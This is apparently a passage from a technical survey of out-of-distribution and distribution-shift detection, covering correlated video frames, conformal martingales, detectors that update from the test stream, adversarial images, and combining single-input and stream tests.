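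Pooling can also hide foreign material within a single input. A digitized tissue slide contains many small patches, and only some may be familiar. Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, score a slide by the patches that best match a familiar diagnosis. In their tests on rare brain cancers, averaging the best ten patches worked better than averaging 50 or 100, which they attribute to irrelevant tissue in the larger sets. This rule suits their goal of recognizing slides that show an unfamiliar disease, but it could miss a small foreign region on an otherwise ordinary slide, because ten familiar-looking patches are enough for the slide to pass.

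### Neighbouring inputs

Correlation limits what pooling can add, and it is often strong between inputs that arrive close together. Suppose that the scores of neighbouring video frames have a correlation of 0.9, that frames two apart have a correlation of 0.9² = 0.81, and so on. For a long stream, n frames then carry as much information about the mean as

n × (1 − 0.9)/(1 + 0.9)

independent ones. For 100 frames this gives about 5. It would take about 1,900 frames to match 100 independent inputs.

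A test that ignores the correlation also raises too many false alarms. If the frames were independent, the average of 100 ordinary scores would exceed 0.16 about 5% of the time. With this correlation, it does so about 35% of the time. Keeping only every 22nd frame lowers the correlation between consecutive kept frames to 0.1, but the operator waits 22 times as long for each observation.

Conformal martingales have the same problem, because correlated frames are not exchangeable even if they all come from P. An alarm can then be correct that the order of the inputs is not random, even when none of the inputs is foreign. In Vovk's experiment, the martingale that lost value on shuffled digits reached 4.71 × 10¹⁸ on the same digits in their original order. All were ordinary handwritten digits, though Vovk considers such an alarm a good reason to retrain the classifier. Rabanser and colleagues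 left the correlation between neighbouring inputs as an open question for their own tests.

### Detectors that learn from the stream

Some detectors use earlier test inputs to judge later ones. OODD (CVPR 2025) keeps a dictionary of features from test inputs that looked out-of-distribution, and updates it during testing. If a later input resembles an entry, OODD rates it as more likely to be out-of-distribution. OODD still judges one input at a time, but it gets some of the benefit of a batch because it can detect a second image from an unfamiliar source by its similarity to the first.

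The verdict on an input then depends on the order in which inputs arrive. For example, suppose the ordinary reference images have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. The detector rejects and stores any input more than 1.2 from all of them. It also rejects any input closer to a stored entry than to any reference image. If an input at 3.5 arrives first, the detector stores it and then rejects an input at 3. If the input at 3 arrives first, the detector accepts it.

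One mistake can also cause another. If the detector stores a rare but ordinary image with a score of 3.3, it will reject an ordinary image with a score of 2.8 that it would otherwise have accepted. To keep the conformal guarantee, the operator also has to score the calibration set again whenever the dictionary changes, because scores computed with different versions of the dictionary are not comparable.

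The opposite kind of contamination affects tests that add every new input to the ordinary reference set, as the original conformal martingales do. Kuang and Xia warn that inputs from after a change enter this set and make later ones look less unusual. Suppose every foreign input scores higher than every ordinary one. After 100 ordinary inputs, the first foreign one has a p-value of about 0.01 or less. After 100 foreign inputs have joined the set, the next one ranks somewhere in the top half, and its p-value averages 0.25. After 900, it averages 0.45, close to the 0.5 average for an ordinary input. An early change is therefore the hardest to detect, and if the test doesn't raise an alarm soon after the change, it may never raise one.

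Kuang and Xia keep the reference set fixed instead. The p-values are then no longer independent, so their test calculates what to expect next from the ranks so far. With n calibration scores, there are n + 1 positions in which a new score can land. If the inputs are ordinary, the probability that input t lands in position j is

(1 + number of earlier inputs in position j) / (n + t)

With nine calibration scores, the first input scores above all nine with probability 1/10. If it does, the second input also scores above all nine with probability 2/11, because the first result suggests that the calibration scores happened to be low. The gambler bets at odds set by these probabilities, and raising an alarm when the gambler's wealth reaches 1/α still keeps the lifetime false-alarm probability at or below α.

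A fixed calibration set also limits how much a stream can help. Scores that keep landing too high could come from a foreign source or from an unlucky calibration set, and more inputs cannot fully settle which. With 1,000 calibration scores and a source that is foreign from the start, the average signal from the 1,000th input is about half that from the first. Kuang and Xia prove that every test with this kind of guarantee has a limit on its power, and only a larger calibration set can raise that limit.

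### When an attacker needs only one input

Waiting for evidence from more samples is especially risky when an attacker chooses the inputs. One altered image may be enough to get past a content filter or a face-recognition system, so the attacker has no reason to send more.

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse et al., 2017) showed that two-sample tests can distinguish a batch of adversarial images from ordinary ones. These tests could not pick out individual adversarial images, so Grosse and colleagues trained the classifier to put adversarial inputs in an extra class.

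Rabanser and colleagues also show how much data a batch test can need. Their best test detected adversarial images 13% of the time in sets of ten, 43% in sets of 100 and 90% in sets of 10,000, averaged over sets in which 10%, 50% or all of the images were adversarial. They do not offer the test as a defence against a determined attacker, because some changes to the input don't show up in the classifier's outputs, and the same is true of any other score.

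An attacker might also exploit a detector that learns from the stream by changing the inputs gradually, so that the detector adds out-of-distribution inputs to its reference set of ordinary ones before the main attack.

### Running both tests

An operator can run a single-sample test and a stream test on the same p-values and respond differently to each. If a system receives 10,000 inputs a day, a single-sample test that rejects p-values of at most 0.001 sends about ten ordinary inputs a day to a person. It also withholds the label of each rejected input before anyone acts on it. When the stream test raises an alarm, the operator inspects the camera, collects a new calibration set or retrains the model.

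The stream test can also look for an excess of single rejections, which largely avoids the dilution described above. Before each input, a gambler bets 1% of the capital that the input's p-value will be at most 0.001. The capital is multiplied by 10.99 if the bet succeeds and shrinks by 1% if it fails. If 1% of the stream lies six standard deviations out, the capital reaches 20 after about 240 inputs on average, two or three of which are foreign. The average score would need about 750 inputs to reach even the 1.645 standard errors that a one-off test requires at a 5% false-alarm rate.

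This bet is poor at detecting a small shift in every input, so it makes sense to divide the capital. Kuang and Xia point out that the average of several test martingales is itself a test martingale, so the guarantee still holds. With half the capital on rare extreme inputs and half on the shift of 0.5, the average reaches the alarm threshold of 20 by the time either martingale reaches 40. Detecting the shift then takes about 30 inputs instead of 24.

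The stream test should receive every p-value, including those of inputs the single-sample test rejects, because those are its best evidence. The system should also store recent inputs. When CUSUM raises an alarm, the last time its total was zero is a rough estimate of when the change began, and a person can use the stored inputs to recheck the labels issued since then.
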